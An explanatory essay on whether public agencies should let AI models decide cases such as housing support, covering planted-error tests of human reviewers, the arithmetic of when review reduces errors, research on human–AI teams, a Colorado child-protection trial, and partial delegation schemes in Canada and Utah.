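Officers who take part in a test on closed files know they are being watched and may read more carefully than usual. A planted-error test measures which errors they catch in ordinary work. Its basic rule is that no planted error may affect a real person's case.

The safest way to test the effect of a faulty summary is to use an invented tenant. The housing office writes a complete file for the tenant and puts it in the queue with the faulty summary. A hidden mark in the record stops the payments and letter software from acting on it. Writing a convincing 60-page file is slow, but the office can adapt closed cases by changing names, dates and details. The main drawback for real tenants is that officers spend time on the invented one.

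The office could also plant an error in the summary of a live case. Another officer would first decide the case from the original file, and software would hold every payment and letter. As soon as the officer being tested entered her decision, the software would show her the error, and she would correct her decision if necessary. This test is more realistic, but it depends on the hold working. A ministry that decides asylum claims should use only closed or invented cases, because a fault in the hold could lead to someone being removed to a dangerous country.

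When a specialist happens to find a real error in a summary, the office should correct the summary for the live case and keep a copy of the faulty version for a later test. It can't knowingly let a wrong summary go forward just to see what the officer does.

Planted errors should be rare. In the physician trials, participants who received flawed recommendations got as many wrong ones as correct ones, which could make an attentive reader suspicious. If a housing officer handles 20 cases a day, one planted error a fortnight is one case in 200 and barely changes the error rate she is used to. The errors should also concern facts that affect the result. Otherwise the office will record a failure when an officer ignores a misspelt street name.

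The number of errors to plant depends on what the office wants to show. Suppose it wants to show that officers catch at least nine out of ten. By the rule of three, 30 planted errors with no misses would be fairly good evidence for this, but officers who catch 95% would manage that only 21% of the time. If the office plants 200 errors and allows up to 12 misses, those officers will pass about 80% of the time, while officers who catch only 90% will pass less than 5% of the time. With 30 officers each receiving one planted error per fortnight, 200 errors take about 14 weeks.

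Officers should know that the office runs such tests but not when. The office should also promise not to discipline anyone over a single miss, or officers will warn each other about suspicious files. Officers have to keep their normal targets during the test. In the Chief Inspector's survey, 84% of asylum decision-makers said senior managers put quantity first. A test that gave such officials extra time would measure how well they review with time they rarely have.

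## Should a model that outperforms its reviewers still be denied authority?

Of the three invented housing offices with the same assistant, the one whose officers always followed it had the lowest error rate, though only by a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose the assistant improves until it recommends the wrong result in 4% of claims, while officers working alone still get 10% wrong. The office would then need a reason other than accuracy to leave the officers in charge.

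### The argument for letting the model decide

The premises of the argument for delegation are that the model makes fewer errors than the officials who review its output, that their review adds errors, delay and cost, and that an institution owes people the more accurate decision.

The second premise isn't obvious, since reviewers also correct errors. Let *e* be the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the officer corrects, and *f* the share of right recommendations that she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

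*ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*

If a model is wrong on 4% of claims, an officer who corrects half of its errors reduces the total number of errors only if she overturns less than 2.1% of its correct recommendations. If she overturns 3%, then in 1,000 claims she removes 20 errors and adds about 29. If the model's error rate falls to 1%, her limit falls to 0.5%, and overturning 3% does more net harm than before. An evidence gate can reduce the share of correct recommendations she overturns, but it usually also reduces the share of errors she corrects.

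The formula gives wrong refusals and wrong awards equal weight, so an office that minds refusals more might still have officers review those.

At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called human review "untenable" because the department no longer has the staff or contractors for it (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents run without a person only if they had "minimal privileges, minimal role" and the department had a strong risk management framework, an analysis of its networks, a buffer zone around them and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view and compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, where the giver remains responsible.

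Staff cuts might lead an agency to give up review, but they aren't evidence that its model decides well. The conditions Rojas listed also suit computer security better than benefits decisions. They limit which systems an agent can reach, but an agent can wrongly refuse a tenant rent support without any unusual privileges.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) considers four possible grounds for such a right: overall accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of reasoning in each case, and wider effects on society. Huq argues that none of them justifies a general right, and that people should instead have a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In one of Huq's examples, public pressure led Flint, Michigan, to give up a very effective tool for finding defective water pipes and return to human judgement, which found far fewer.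 *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq in The Regulatory Review, adds that there is no reason to prefer human errors unless machine errors are harder to correct.

### Do people and models decide better together?

The office wouldn't have to choose between its officers and the model if the two together did better than either alone. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination scored 0.46 higher than the better of the two when people were stronger, and 0.54 lower when the AI was stronger. These figures are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

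Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. By October 2026 the analysis covered 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of those without it. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

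The average doesn't show that AI should decide alone, because in some of these experiments the person did better than the AI. The standard is also slightly too high, because when a person and an AI are equally good, one will score higher by luck, and an equally good combination will seem to fall short. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that results varied widely and that the performance measures included speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. Still, the loss of 0.54 in the earlier experiments applies directly to an office whose model is better than its officers.

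Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although this finding is exploratory. The average also has clear exceptions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made the final decision with input from a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of people alone and the model alone. All three setups included output from conventional planning software.

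The way the office combines the judgements may explain part of the difference. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that gains are well documented when researchers combine independent judgements statistically, but less well understood when people react to AI output. Suppose each claim has only two possible results, the officer decides it without seeing the model's answer, and the officer's errors are independent of the model's. Both are wrong in 0.4% of claims, and they disagree in 13.2%. If a second officer settles the disagreements and gets 10% of those wrong, the total error rate is about 1.7%, below the model's 4%.

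A reviewer who is worse than the model can still improve its decisions if their errors are independent, but in practice they rarely are. This design also saves no time, so an office that adopted the model because it was short of officers wouldn't have the staff for it.

### A field experiment in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested combining human judgment with a risk score, rather than a language model, on real decisions. In a Colorado county, teams of about five social workers met each weekday to choose which reported families to investigate. For randomly selected households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Software calculated the score mainly from the family's past contact with the authorities. The trial ran for 17 months and included 4,681 children.

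The teams investigated about 30% of the children whether or not they had the score, but the score helped them choose which ones. Children in households with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 43% fewer to 2% more. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just statistically significant. The workers' notes suggest that the score directed their attention to family structure and recent changes. They didn't simply investigate the children with the highest scores.

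Nobody tested the algorithm alone, because state law requires an investigation in some cases whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. When workers who didn't have the score made the same choice as the algorithm would have, Grimon and Mills used the real outcome. They assumed that children picked only by the workers would have been no worse off without an investigation, and tried a range of values for how much an investigation would have helped children picked only by the algorithm.

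Even with these generous assumptions, the algorithm alone did no better than workers with the score. Those workers did slightly better for plausible benefits, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The abstract's conclusion that workers with the score would outperform automation is therefore somewhat overstated on harm to children. The evidence on fairness is clearer, since the algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided workers did.

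The workers heard the current allegation read out in full, but the algorithm never had it. A language model could reduce that advantage because it can read the caller's report too. The trial is therefore good evidence for keeping people who have information the software lacks, but much weaker evidence for keeping an officer who has only the file the model has already read.

### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

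A tenant who loses her support can reasonably ask why, and who is responsible. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready for, and that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted. The second point is weaker for language models, which can read a tenant's letter as well as numerical data. Like Green, they think people often review algorithmic output badly.

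In an April 2026 lecture, the legal scholar Eric Posner doubted that the reasons an AI gives are what produced its decision (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). But he also described a gap between how human judges justify their decisions and how they make them. Officer 27's "In hospital at deadline, para 14" was not a full account of her thinking either.

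An officer decides knowing that a supervisor can question her, retrain her or take her off a case. If the model decides instead, the manager who approved it can answer for the system as a whole but never considered this tenant's file.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) focuses on the person affected rather than the official, and asks whether that person can understand, question and reshape the decision. By this standard, an automatic refusal that lists the facts behind it and offers a conversation with an officer the next day might be better than a signed form letter after eight weeks. The objection therefore supports a right to reasons and a proper challenge more strongly than it supports a rule that a person must make every first decision.

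### One error, many tenants

A model's errors tend to repeat. Suppose the error rates above apply to tenants who are entitled to support, and a tenant who is wrongly refused can apply again. If a different officer decides the second application, and the officers' errors are independent, 1% of entitled tenants (10% of 10%) are wrongly refused twice. A model that misses a scanned letter will probably miss it again, so the model would wrongly refuse nearly 4% twice. The officers make more mistakes but may leave fewer people without support in the end, although officers with the same training will share some errors.

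On the other hand, repeated errors are easier to correct. Once the office discovers that the model overlooks scanned letters, it can rerun every affected file overnight, whereas it has to find its officers' scattered mistakes one at a time. This answers the objection well, provided somebody notices the fault. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

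### A good average and a badly served group

The 4% error rate could also hide a much higher rate for some tenants. Suppose the model gets 2% of claims wrong for nine tenants in ten, but 22% for the remaining tenth, whose papers are mostly in another language. The average is still 4%. If officers get 10% wrong in both groups, delegating decisions to the model would cut errors by more than half overall but more than double them for these tenants.

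*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging a data-driven rule by how far it considers individual circumstances, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm a mistake would do. A model's average performance does not measure any of these for a particular tenant.

Officials can also treat some groups worse than others. In the Colorado trial, workers who didn't see the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. Among workers who saw it, the rates were similar, though the trial included only about 170 Black children. The office should therefore compare the model's errors with its officers' errors for each group. In the example, it could send files with foreign-language papers to officers and leave the rest to the model. The total error rate would then fall to 2.8%, lower than the model or the officers could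 achieve alone.

### When there is no agreed right answer

An institution can say that a model outperforms officials only if it has a right answer to compare them with. When a city has more homeless households than housing places, it can give priority to the most vulnerable or to those who would benefit most, and these principles often favour different people.

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models would rank households for services in St. Louis. Two small models compared pairs of households using the households' answers to real intake questionnaires, and software turned the comparisons into a ranking. Each model ran twice on the same households. The correlation between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Correlations with the city's official vulnerability scores were close to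 zero, between −0.20 and 0.22.

The researchers ran these models on their own computers to protect confidentiality. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 would do. In a separate test on ten published pairs of households, larger models such as GPT-4 usually made the same choice each time they were given the same pair. But without a prediction of each household's risk, they favoured the needier household in some pairs and the other household in the rest, much as untrained people did.

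Caseworkers don't provide a clear standard either. The official scores predicted which families and young people received intensive help hardly better than chance, partly because suitable housing was not always available. A better model would probably produce a stable ranking, but this wouldn't show that it had used the right principle. The city itself has to choose the principle, and Huq would also keep machines out of decisions that require moral judgement.

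In Posner's experiments, AI models applied settled rules without a mistake to a complicated problem about which jurisdiction's law governed, while human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors. In a war crimes case, the judges were slightly influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was, but the AI was not. Posner regards this strictness as a possible weakness and wants a person to decide close cases "so we can argue about it".

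### Delegating only part of the decision

An institution can delegate some decisions to a model and keep others. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that an institution that checks only a system's overall results will detect harm to individuals late. They recommend that a person approve cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable people. There are three other ways to divide the work, and each needs its own evidence.

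| Arrangement | At the housing office | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval with human refusal | The model grants clear claims, and officers decide the rest. | The error rate in a random sample of approvals, and a test of whether officers refuse a file more often when they know the model did not approve it |
| Delegation of reversible, low-stakes decisions | The model gives tenants two more weeks to send a missing document. | Follow-up of a random sample, to show how often errors occur and whether staff reverse them before they do harm |
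| Delegation with appeal | The model decides every claim, and an officer new to the case hears appeals. | The error rate among refused tenants who did not appeal, for each group |

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses software to approve the eligibility part of routine applications, according to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. An officer then checks whether the person may enter Canada, makes the final decision and can overturn the software's approval. For some types of application, rules written by officers can automate the whole approval. According to IRCC's *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS*, family applications that the model doesn't approve go to officers for individual assessment.

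This arrangement saves time on easy cases. If files take half an hour each and the housing office's model granted 700 of every 1,000 claims, officers could spend an hour and 40 minutes on each of the remaining 300 without working longer. But officers may be more suspicious of a claim because the model didn't approve it. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that applicants who were refused or delayed often can't tell whether automated sorting affected their case. To measure any effect, the office could take a random share of the claims the model would have approved and mix them, unlabelled, with the others sent to officers. Automatic approval is also unsuitable for allocating scarce housing, because granting one household a place means refusing another.

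Utah is delegating prescription renewals to an AI system from the company Doctronic in a trial. The system covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It can't start or change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Healthesystems reports that physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before release and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Fortune (2026) instead says the first stage covers 250 renewals for each category of medicine.

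In the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If the system had acted alone, it would have granted renewals that physicians opposed in about 6.5% of all requests. The sample was small, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and automation bias may have raised the agreement rate. Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the programme. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

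The staged design is sensible, but 250 patients are too few to rule out rare harm. Even if none were seriously harmed, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, or 240 people in 20,000. A renewal is also reversible only if somebody notices the problem in time, so Utah needs to track patient outcomes as well as whether physicians agree.

Delegation with appeal, which British law now permits for many decisions, relies on the people affected to find errors. Huq argues in Psyche that individual appeals against automated school grades would tend to favour better-off pupils, and that appeals can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose the housing model wrongly refuses 100 tenants, 20 of them appeal, and officers correct 15 of those refusals. The other 85 tenants still have no support, even though three-quarters of the justified appeals succeeded.

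Huq would rather let people challenge the system's general performance. The housing office could allow both kinds of challenge. If a tenant won an appeal because the model had overlooked a scanned letter, the office would correct her case and then recheck every other refusal with a scanned letter in the file, whether or not the tenant had appealed.
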